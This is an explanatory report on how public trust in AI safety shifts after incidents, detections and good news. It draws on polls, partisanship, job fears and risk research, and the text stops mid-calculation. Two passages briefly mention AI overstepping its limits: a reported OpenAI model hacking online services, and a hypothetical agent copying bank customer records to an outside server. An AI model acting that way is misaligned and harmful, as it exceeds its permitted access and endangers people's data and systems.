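# How public trust in AI safety responds to incidents, detections and good news over time

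## What is public trust in AI safety, and how is it measured?

Public trust in AI safety is people's willingness to rely on an AI system, a company or a regulator that they cannot check for themselves. Almost no one who asks a chatbot about a drug dose has seen the developer's test results or could easily judge them, so people decide whether to rely on the answer based on other things, such as past experience or a belief that some authority oversees the chatbot.

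This willingness changes with events. Researchers disagree about how much opinion shifts, and for how long, when an AI system does damage, an engineer catches a fault in time, or a year passes without news. They argued over the same question for nuclear power, food and vaccines before they turned to AI, where there is less evidence and most of the polling comes from the United States.

### Trust, confidence and risk perception

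Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher argued in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model* (2003) that people cooperate with whoever manages a risk for two separate reasons: they think the manager shares their values, or the manager has performed well before. They called the judgement about values "trust" and the expectation based on past performance "confidence". A passenger who boards a plane because planes nearly always land safely is acting on confidence. A patient with no record to go on, who lets a new doctor try a new treatment because the doctor seems to want what the patient wants, is acting on trust. Public trust, in the sense of a willingness to rely, can come from both.

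Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) tested the model in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*. They asked 152 students at University College London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures varied around the true risk with a standard deviation of 5%, and the other's with 20%. Each adviser also came with a photograph and a short text expressing opinions that either matched or contradicted the student's own. After 16 rounds with feedback, the students judged 16 more risks without it. They relied more on the adviser with the better record and on the one who shared their values, and neither effect depended on the other.

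The same experiment gives a reason to read polls with caution, since polls record only what people say. On a scale where 0.5 means equal trust in both advisers, trust in the better adviser was about 0.60 when inferred from the students' estimates and about 0.56 in their stated ratings. The gap is small and the subjects were mostly teenagers, but their estimates tracked the advisers' quality better than their ratings did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the related point that perceived trust can be a poor guide to how trustworthy an AI system is.

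Risk perception differs from trust because it is people's judgment of how likely and how bad a harm would be, regardless of who manages the hazard. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. That share could rise after a real hack even if trust in the company that disclosed it stayed the same. *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021) reviewed research on how the two relate and concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and with the people asked. Most of the studies were surveys, which can show fear and distrust rising together but reveal little about whether one causes the other.

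A person can have confidence in a chatbot while distrusting its maker and seeing AI as a risk. For example, a woman asks a chatbot for recipes and draft emails every day. After hundreds of decent answers, she is confident that the next will be decent too. She may still suspect that the company would misuse her conversations, which is distrust, and think it quite likely that her brother will lose his job to AI, which is risk perception.

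Many Americans use AI despite having little trust in it or in the companies that develop it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 49% of American adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily. In the same survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Pew's question uses the word "confidence", but it belongs under public trust because it asks about responsible conduct. The shares of users and doubters add up to 108%, so at least 8% of adults must be both, and the real overlap is probably much larger. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% had used AI to research a topic and 76% thought they could trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever, so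 at least 27% of adults must be in both groups.

Using AI is weak evidence of trusting it. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* that people also use a technology because it is convenient, because an employer requires it or because they have no alternative. One interviewee used AI drafts for work that hardly mattered and checked specialised answers against academic sources.

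### The objects of trust

Polls on AI measure trust in at least five different things: the technology as a whole, a product, a company, the company's leaders and the regulator. Opinion of one can change while opinion of another stays the same. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67% between 2024 and 2026, while the figure for companies was 59% both times. The changes within each party were much larger, with doubt about the government falling from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rising from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which is a likelier explanation for these changes than anything an AI system did.

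A company and its leader can also get very different ratings. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ranked 15th for reputation among the hundred most visible brands in America. Yet TechSpot reported that in a CNBC poll, only 24% of respondents trusted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while 31% trusted Sam Altman of OpenAI. The comparison is loose because the CNBC poll covered only people aged 18 to 34 (Common Dreams, 2026). Ratings of leaders also depend on whether respondents have heard of them. In Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), 31% of adults were not familiar with Altman and another 24% had no opinion either way.

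Journalists and campaigners often quote a poll about trust in one thing as if it measured trust in another. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. The question covers banks, shops and employers as much as AI developers. A headline saying that only a quarter of Americans trust AI would be wrong, because respondents were judging how businesses behave rather than how good the technology is.

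People do not always separate their trust in AI systems from their trust in the companies that build them. Lai and colleagues interviewed 68 students and teachers at a Chinese high school, and one of them distrusted generative AI in general because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission. The study's ten-item trust scale leaves out privacy and accountability to keep the measure clean, so it may miss this person's reason for distrust.

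### Incidents, detections and successful defences

A safety incident is a publicly reported event in which an AI system caused harm or behaved dangerously. For example, TechSpot mentions that an advanced OpenAI model hacked several online services, including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models.

A detection event is public news that someone has found a dangerous behaviour or flaw, whether or not it has done harm. For example, a university team might announce that users can trick a popular chatbot into revealing other people's messages, when nobody knows whether anyone has tried. A successful defence is a detection event in which someone stopped the problem before it did serious harm. For example, a bank's staff might notice an AI agent trying to copy customer records to an outside server and shut it down before any are sent.

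Real events don't always fit these definitions. The bank's story is a successful defence if the bank tells it first, but it may look like an incident if a newspaper reports it first, because the agent did behave dangerously. Successful defences are also hard to study, since a company that stops a problem may never mention it.

### How to read a poll trend

Poll results depend heavily on how the pollster finds respondents. A probability sample is drawn at random from the population, while an opt-in panel takes whoever signs up. Pollsters weight both kinds to match the population on traits such as age and education, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences between the sample and the population, or for careless answers. Max Roser of Our World in Data gives an example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans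 under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its probability-based panel, 3% agreed.

Even a good random sample misses the true figure by some amount, and the margin of error describes how large that miss is likely to be. At the usual 95% level the formula is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{D\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of respondents, *p* is the share giving an answer and *D* is the design effect, a penalty for the extra noise that weighting adds. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67. With *p* at one half, that gives about 3.5 percentage points either way, as if the center had drawn a simple random sample of some 790 people. A comparison of two separate polls carries the error of both. For two polls of this size the margin on the change is about 4.9 points,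 so a move of three or four points may be nothing at all. Subgroups are worse. The survey had 213 respondents under 30, and if the same design effect applies to them, their margin is nearly nine points.

Net scores make small changes in opinion look bigger. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), favourable views of AI rose from 42% to 46% in a month and unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%, so the net score rose by ten points.

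A poll's margin of error covers only sampling error, which arises by chance from who is selected. Washington Post-Ipsos (2026) warns that polls have other sources of error, and notes that the pollsters reformatted their questions in January 2024, when they moved from telephone interviews to an online questionnaire. A jump in a trend line at such a change may be due to the new format.

Most trends come from repeated cross-sections, in which the pollster asks a fresh sample the same question each time and compares the totals. A panel survey goes back to the same people. Pollsters also call their standing pool of respondents a panel, though they may draw a different sample from it each time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned 1,241 people in February–March 2026 and again in June–July, so it could measure one change both ways. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area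 rose by 11.8 points between the two full samples (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6) and by 12.5 points within the same individuals (9.0 to 16.1). The second interval is narrower because each person is compared with their own earlier answer.

A panel also shows individual changes that cancel out in the totals. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States went from 42% to 39%, a difference well within chance. But the correlation between people's answers in the two waves was only 0.64, so a fair number had moved in opposite directions. Some had changed their minds, and others had answered a vague question a little differently on another day.

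### Five surveys, five wordings

Question wording can matter more than everything above. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all with probability samples. Quinnipiac's interviewers called randomly generated phone numbers, and the other four pollsters used online panels they had recruited at random. The Pew figures come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

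| Survey | Dates (2026) | Respondents | What they judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
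| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | none | 34% |
| Ipsos for ABC News | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 57% | none | 42% |

The positive share runs from 9% to 42%, and the low figures come from surveys that offered a middle answer. Gallup, for example, let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Its positive share was 9% in May, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's March survey, but optimism did not fall by 25 points in two months. If the two surveys were otherwise alike, Gallup's 52% would split in Quinnipiac's format into 16 points of harm, 25 points of good and 11 points of no opinion. One survey asked about AI in general and the other about daily life, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the people who choose the middle answer include more mild optimists than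 mild pessimists.

Two further comparisons suggest that wording accounts for most of the spread. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that most respondents called AI's impact on society mixed and only 10% called it positive, whereas 42% were positive in the poll Ipsos ran for ABC News. Different pollsters also get similar results when they ask nearly the same question. YouGov (2026) found that 16% of Americans expected mostly or entirely positive effects on society, and Gottfried and colleagues also found 16% when they asked about the next twenty years.

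More people are negative than positive in all five surveys in Roser's set, despite their different wording. Even in the Ipsos poll, the gap is 15 points, far too wide to be due to chance. When polls ask different questions, it is sound to compare the direction of their results, but not the size of the gaps.

The phrase "no matter how you ask" in Roser's title still goes a little too far. The Ipsos respondents called AI bad for society by 57% to 42%, but split almost evenly, 50% to 49%, on whether it was good for them personally. In the spring wave of the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. Results vary even more on questions about whether people view AI favourably overall. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll from around the start of March in which 26% of registered voters viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively.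 *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reported a July HarrisX poll in which 56% of registered voters were favourable and 36% unfavourable. Far more voters were neutral or undecided in the NBC poll, 28% against 8%, but that explains only part of the gap, because among voters who took a side, 36% were favourable in the NBC poll and 61% in the HarrisX poll.

The five questions in Roser's comparison are not about trust but about feelings, or about expected harm and benefit, which is closer to risk perception. Gallup did ask about trust in the same survey, and 27% of adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, while 9% thought AI does more good than harm. So at least 18% had some trust in businesses without thinking that AI is good on balance. If more people say after an accident that AI does more harm than good, trust has not necessarily fallen.

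## How have attitudes to AI changed since 2021?

Americans are much more worried about AI than they were in 2021, but nearly all of the increase came in one step. Pew Research Center asks adults every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the whole series. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited and 18% were more excited than concerned. By June 2026, the figures were 52% and 9%.

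| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

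Fourteen points of the 15-point rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, turned AI from something people had read about into something they or their children could use. This launch probably had more to do with the shift, the largest in these years, than any accident did. A change of method can't explain the jump, because Pew Research Center (2026) ran this panel entirely online until June 2024 and only later added telephone interviews.

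Since 2023 the total has stayed between 50% and 52%. Pew puts the margin of error of its June 2026 survey at 1.8 points. If the other years' samples were about as precise, a difference between two polls is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds 2.5 points, and no two polls since 2023 differ by that much. These polls would therefore not show the effect of an AI accident that made 2% of adults more worried, or of one that frightened 10% of adults in September but that they had forgotten by the following June.

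Opposite changes in two age groups also cancel out in the flat total. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The older group moved to the middle answer, and the share who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 7% in 2023 to 8% in 2026. Among adults under 30, concern has risen by about eight points a year since 2024, so a researcher who polls them six months before an incident and six months after it should expect a rise of that size even if the incident had no effect.

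### Trust in businesses

Gallup and Bentley University have surveyed trust in businesses to use AI responsibly every year since 2023. Trust rose for two years to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in May 2026, still slightly above its level in 2023 and 2024. The four-point drop is probably real, but small. Its margin of error is about three points if the 2025 sample was about as large as the 2026 one and weighting added as much noise as in the Annenberg survey. Trust fell much more among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

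Answers to Gallup's question on harm and good followed a similar path. In 2023, 40% of Americans thought that AI does more harm than good. The figure fell to 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's total barely shows the dip. Comparing only the last two Gallup polls would give the impression that opinion is turning against AI, but the 2026 figure is almost the same as the 2023 one.

People rated AI's work more highly in 2026 than in 2023, which is some evidence that a run of failures did not cause the fall in trust. The share who thought AI drives a car worse than people do fell by seven points, and the shares who thought it gives worse financial and medical advice fell by six and five. This is only suggestive, because Gallup gives no figures for 2025, and the ratings might have been higher then and fallen since. Chatbot use has also grown, from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49%, according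 to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026).

### What users write

Polls mix people who use AI every day with people who never use it. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) covers a group made up largely of users. The researchers collected 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit communities, written between the release of ChatGPT and June 2025. Five crowd workers read each of 2,690 posts and marked it as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. The researchers used the posts on which at least three workers agreed to train and test language models that could label the rest.

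Trust slightly outweighed distrust over the period, and the balance shifted around major model releases. The most common reason posters gave for either attitude was their own experience of using the models, ahead of reports from the media or experts.

In this report's terms, most of what the study counts as trust would be confidence. One post labelled as trust came from someone delighted with a physics cheat sheet that ChatGPT had helped to write, and one labelled as distrust complained that GPT-4 no longer followed instructions. Neither poster was judging whether OpenAI could keep a dangerous model under control. The labels are also rough, as agreement between the crowd workers was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

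The gap between Reddit and the polls is about what one would expect, since the forum is full of AI users. In a June 2025 poll of 1,112 adults from its opt-in panel, YouGov (2025) found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to affect society positively and 27% negatively. Among all adults, the figures were 26% and 47%. Users may like AI because it has worked well for them, or they may use it because they already liked it. If personal experience matters as much as the posts suggest, a chatbot that suddenly gets worse could damage customers' goodwill toward a company more than a hack they only read about.

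### Outside the United States

The 2023 jump also appeared outside the United States. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reproduces results from Ipsos surveys in about 30 countries. The share of people who said that products and services using AI made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, almost the same increase as in Pew's data. It was 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, when Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults between 21 March and 4 April. The set of countries changed over the years, which could shift the average slightly.

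Optimism also grew. The share of people who thought that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025, with gains of 12 points in Germany and 10 in France. Nervousness and optimism can rise together, which is a good reason not to treat them as opposites. Answers to the question closest to trust hardly changed. In 2023, 50% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, compared with 48% in 2025.

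Differences between countries are far larger than any of these changes. In Singapore, 81% of respondents trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, as did 76% in Indonesia. The average was 54%, and the United States was lowest at 31%. Singaporeans use many of the same American models and can read about the same failures, so their opinion of their government probably explains more of the 50-point gap than their knowledge of AI. Some of the gap may also come from the samples. Stanford HAI cautions, about another survey in the same chapter, that online respondents in emerging economies tend to be younger, more urban and better educated.

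National opinion can still change quickly. In India, nervousness about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by only two.

### Events or party cues?

Liberal and conservative Americans have diverged in how much they worry about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Even if only 250 liberals had answered each time, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about ten points.

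Concern did not rise steadily in between. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a poll of 1,110 adults from around the start of December 2024 in which only 36% were concerned, a smaller share than in either camp the year before. YouGov found 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. Many people do not seem to feel this concern strongly. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

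Opinions like that are easy for a party to shift, so the change among liberals might have little to do with anything an AI system did. There is a rough way to check. If an alarming event is at work, people on both sides should grow more worried. If they are taking cues from their party, the two sides should move apart, especially when the White House changes hands. Write Δ_D for the change among Democrats or liberals and Δ_R for the change among Republicans or conservatives. Then

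$$\text{common part}=\frac{\Delta_D+\Delta_R}{2},\qquad \text{partisan part}=\frac{\Delta_D-\Delta_R}{2}$$

The common part is the shift both sides share, and the partisan part is each side's difference from that shift. The calculation assumes that cues move both sides by the same amount in opposite directions, which may well be wrong.

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023. By June 2025, in a survey of 5,023 adults, the figures were 50% and 51%. Pew also found that overall doubt about American companies did not change between 2024 and February 2026, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

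| Attitude | Period | Source | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Common part | Partisan part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts government can regulate AI | 2024 to Feb 2026 | Pew Research Center | +20 | −9 | +5.5 | +14.5 |
| Doubts companies will be responsible | 2024 to Feb 2026 | Pew Research Center | +6 | −7 | −0.5 | +6.5 |
| More concerned than excited | 2023 to June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop | +5 | −9 | −2 | +7 |
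| Worries that AI will end humanity | 2023 to Sept 2026 | YouGov | +19 | −1 | +9 | +10 |
| Opposes new data centres nearby | Spring to summer 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | +12 | +15 | +13.5 | −1.5 |

Nearly everything in the first three rows is partisan. This is expected for the government, which changed hands between the surveys. In spring 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults whether Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better or worse than Donald Trump. Respondents had no Harris administration to judge, but 73% of Democrats said better and 68% of Republicans said worse. AI was still the least partisan of the eight subjects in that set of questions. On immigration, 85% of Democrats said better and 85% of Republicans said worse.

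The change in attitudes to the companies is harder to explain, because they did not change hands. Democrats may have come to see them as allies of a president they dislike. Differences in experience may also contribute, since users tend to think better of AI. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, regular use was less common among the very liberal (18%) than among the very conservative (28%). But people who distrust AI companies presumably also use their products less, so distrust could explain the lower use instead.

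The change in fear of extinction divides about evenly into a shared rise and a partisan effect. On this reading, something raised fear by about nine points on both sides, and party feeling then roughly doubled the rise among liberals and cancelled it among conservatives. Events could account for some of the shared rise, since YouGov's September figures came after several widely reported safety incidents. The low figures of late 2024 and early 2025 fit this reading, because a change that depended only on who was president should have appeared by March 2025. But there are no separate figures for liberals and conservatives at those dates, so the timing is only weak evidence.

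Party cues cannot explain the last row, because Democrats and Republicans both turned against new data centres in their own area. Support fell from 21% to 14% in the four months between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two waves. Respondents' wider views of AI moved much less. Within the panel, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 7.1.

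Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group. This is another result that party cues do not predict, since a Republican was in the White House throughout. The parties agree more on policy than on whom to trust. In surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, large majorities of both parties wanted a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI (Voice of the People, *Common Ground 2026*, 2026).

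### Fear for jobs

None of this shows that safety incidents caused the recent loss of trust, and fear for jobs is a serious rival explanation. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. On a similar question about the next twenty years, McClain and Park found a rise from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In both surveys, this fear grew fastest among young adults, whose trust also fell most. Among under-30s in the Gallup survey, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%, while the share expecting more fell from 14% to 5%.

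Pew's age groups allow a closer comparison between 2024 and 2026:

| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs | Change in share more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65+ | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The more a group's fear for jobs grew, the more its general concern grew. This is weak evidence that fear for jobs drives the trend, because with only four groups the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. A general gloom about AI could also explain the pattern by affecting the answers to both questions. Fear for jobs may also account for part of the party gap. The Washington Times (2026) reports an Axios Harris poll in which 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages.

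The best evidence that fear for jobs didn't sour opinion of AI comes from the first half of 2025, when opinion worsened but workers became no more afraid for their own jobs. YouGov found that the share of Americans expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Distrust of AI's ability to give accurate information rose from 43% to 50% between March and June. The share of workers worried about losing work or hours to AI was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025, while the share who expected fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

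Opinion may have soured less than YouGov's figures suggest. Pew surveyed more than four times as many people in the same month and found concern at 50%, one point lower than the previous August. The two organisations asked different questions, and YouGov's opt-in panel may be more volatile. However, opinion did not rebound quickly. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), a January poll of 1,133 adults, found a positive share of 26%, the same as in June.

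Worries about privacy and children's online safety are at least as common as worries about jobs. In the summer wave of the Annenberg survey, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security over the next ten years and 61% on children's safety online, compared with 58% for employment. Annenberg asked about these areas only once, so its figures can't show whether the worries have grown. A leak of private conversations might increase worry about privacy, and a scandal over a children's chatbot might increase worry about children's safety, so incidents could affect the trend in attitudes through worries unrelated to jobs.

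The four-point fall in trust that Gallup measured came in a year when the share of people expecting AI to destroy jobs rose by six points. To attribute the fall to a hack or a misbehaving model, researchers would need polls taken weeks apart that show trust dropping faster after the news than before it, while fear for jobs held steady.

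## Does bad news change trust more than good news?

Bad news usually changes trust more than good news does, a pattern risk researchers call the asymmetry principle. The gap shrinks or reverses for some hazards and some kinds of news. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, used the principle to explain why people so easily lose trust in those who manage dangerous technologies.

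### Slovic's nuclear plant

Slovic and his colleagues asked 103 college students to imagine a nuclear power plant and gave them 45 invented news items about its management. Some of the news was good, such as careful selection and training of staff, and some was bad, such as falsified records. The students rated how much each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers. They rated each item as though it were the only one, according to the archived record of the survey, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998).

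Slovic reported only how many students gave the most extreme answers. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) calculated averages from the same data on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07, so the average bad item changed trust about one and a half times as much as the average good one. The difference is clear, but much smaller than Slovic suggests when he writes that a single mistake can destroy trust "in an instant".

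The effects also varied widely around the averages, and some good news changed trust more than some bad news. The good news that raised trust most was that a local board had the authority to close the plant. Among the bad news, falsified records and staff drunk on the job lowered trust most, and a failure to give to local charities lowered it least.

Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry. Bad events are more visible, because an accident or a lie happens on a particular day, whereas reporters have nothing to write about when a plant runs safely. Bad events also affect trust more than good events do once people hear of them. People find the sources of bad news more believable than the sources of good news. Finally, distrust reinforces itself, because people who distrust a manager avoid the contact that might change their minds and interpret new events in light of their suspicions.

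The survey mainly tests the claim about weight. Every student read all 45 items, so a difference in visibility can't explain the result, and the items came without a named source for the students to doubt. Visibility and credibility could still make the asymmetry larger outside a survey. Eiser and White describe an experiment by Siegrist and Cvetkovich in which people were more willing to trust a message that a food colouring was harmful than a message that it was safe.

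It is less clear that bad news about AI is more visible. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news leans strongly towards cautionary stories about AI, while journalists elsewhere balance caution with innovation and collaboration. But Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes news coverage of AI as mostly neutral. Even if cautionary stories dominate, that would show only that Americans read more bad news, and each piece might still affect them no more than a piece of good news does.

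Slovic's survey has two weaknesses that also affect the work built on it. The students predicted how they would react to invented events, and people can be wrong about that. The good and bad items were also not all matched. Good record-keeping is the opposite of poor record-keeping, but no item on the good list is the opposite of being drunk in a control room. If the bad items were more extreme, the averages would differ even among people who weighed good and bad news equally.

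### Prior beliefs

Slovic chose a technology that many people already feared, so his students may have given more weight to bad news because it agreed with what they thought. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, tested this in two surveys, using news about the nuclear power and food supply industries. People who distrusted an industry at the outset still trusted it less than other people did after both good and bad news. People with little trust in the nuclear industry also judged bad news to be more informative than good news, and more informative than trusting people judged it to be.

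The next test was a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which most people there with a view on it opposed. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, found, like Slovic, that bad events affected trust more than good ones overall. But people with clear opinions, for or against, interpreted events to fit those opinions, and bad news had the greater effect only among people with intermediate attitudes.

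Averages can make the public look biased towards bad news when people are only biased towards news they already agree with. Suppose that opponents of a technology lower their trust by 4 points after bad news and raise it by 2 after good news, while supporters lower theirs by 2 and raise it by 4. If 70% of the public are opponents and the rest are supporters, bad news lowers average trust by 3.4 points and good news raises it by 2.6. The best evidence in the British study that bad news has some extra effect of its own therefore comes from the undecided respondents.

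Eiser and White report a similar result for food additives. Bad news about colourings had more effect than good news only among people who already disliked colourings. Good news about vitamins, which people generally like, tended to have more effect than bad news.

However, trust can fall more easily than it rises even when people do not dread a technology. For *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organizations*, Conchie and Burns surveyed 393 student nurses about risks at work. Open communication raised the nurses' trust in those who managed the risks, but by less than its negative counterpart lowered it.

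### Events and policies

The form of the news also matters. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) sorted Slovic's 45 items into single events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, and lasting policies, such as careful training. They then wrote new items that separated the two more clearly and tested them on about 36 people, using a scale from −3 to +3.

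| News about a nuclear plant | Fall in trust after bad news | Rise in trust after good news | Fall divided by rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's items, single events | 5.10 | 2.50 | 2.0 |
| Slovic's items, policies | 4.35 | 3.64 | 1.2 |
| New items, single events | 1.55 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| New items, policies | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.0 |

Bad events had about twice the effect of good ones in both studies. For policies, the difference was small in Slovic's data and disappeared with the new items, mostly because good policies raised trust far more than good events did. A good policy raised trust about as much as a bad policy lowered it. For a manager, announcing a binding rule looks more likely to build trust than publicising a good week.

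When White and Eiser applied the items to the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively than nuclear power, good policies affected trust more than bad ones. But single bad events still affected trust more than single good ones.

*Trust in the Safety of Tourist Destinations* (Eitzinger and Wiedemann, 2008) found in an online survey of 640 people that proper safety measures at a destination raised trust at least as much as their absence lowered it, and sometimes more. Eitzinger and Wiedemann attribute this to the risk being voluntary, because tourists choose where to go, whereas people who live near a nuclear plant rarely chose to have it there. But safety measures are standing conditions, more like policies than events, and White and Eiser's results suggest that good and bad news of that kind would change trust by similar amounts whether or not the risk is voluntary. A survey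 about specific events, such as a hotel fire, might have found that bad news had the larger effect.

### Why bad news might weigh more

Psychologists have offered three main explanations. The simplest is negativity bias, in which people pay more attention to bad information and give it more weight just because it is bad. Research on attention, learning and decisions under risk supports such a bias in general. But Eiser and White point out a problem with using it to explain trust. If people stopped trusting after a single failure, trust would soon disappear, and it has not.

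A different explanation is diagnosticity, or how strongly a piece of news distinguishes a trustworthy manager from an untrustworthy one. Honest people hardly ever steal, but thieves behave honestly most of the time, so one theft is much stronger evidence about a person's honesty than one honest day. White and Eiser favour this explanation because a policy covers many occasions and an event only one. Diagnosticity would also explain the effect of the local board with authority to close the plant. A careless manager would be reluctant to accept such a board, so its existence is good evidence that the plant's managers are careful.

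Diagnosticity does not explain everything in the table, though. If broader news is always more informative, a bad policy should lower trust more than a bad event does. In Slovic's data it lowered trust less, and with the new items only slightly more. Perhaps people see a falsified record as proof of bad character and poor planning as a sign of incompetence, but the ratings cannot show that.

The third explanation is confirmation of prior belief, in which people accept news that agrees with what they think and explain away the rest. It accounts best for the British food survey and the vitamin results. The pharmaceutical results also fit, and Eiser and White cite them as evidence for it, although their 2005 paper presented the same results as support for diagnosticity. Comparing the industries can't separate the two explanations, because nuclear power and pharmaceuticals differ both in how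 dangerous people think they are and in how much people like them.

It can be rational to discount good news from people one distrusts. If a company announces that it has passed its own safety audit, a doubter can reply that a careless company would announce the same. The announcement is weak evidence to the doubter because of what they already believe about the company. In a survey, this would look like a bias towards prior belief, though the doubter may only be judging how informative the announcement is.

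### How many clean years undo an accident?

A simple calculation shows how large an asymmetry sound reasoning can produce. Suppose that operators of a hazardous plant are either careful or careless, and that the public can't tell which. Careful operators have an accident in 1% of years and careless ones in 5%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of these chances:

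$$\text{after an accident:}\quad \frac{0.05}{0.01}=5 \qquad\qquad \text{after a clean year:}\quad \frac{0.99}{0.95}\approx 1.042$$

An accident multiplies the odds that the operator is careless by 5. A clean year multiplies the odds that the operator is careful by only 1.042, because careless operators also get through 95% of years without an accident. The number of clean years needed to bring the odds back to where they were is

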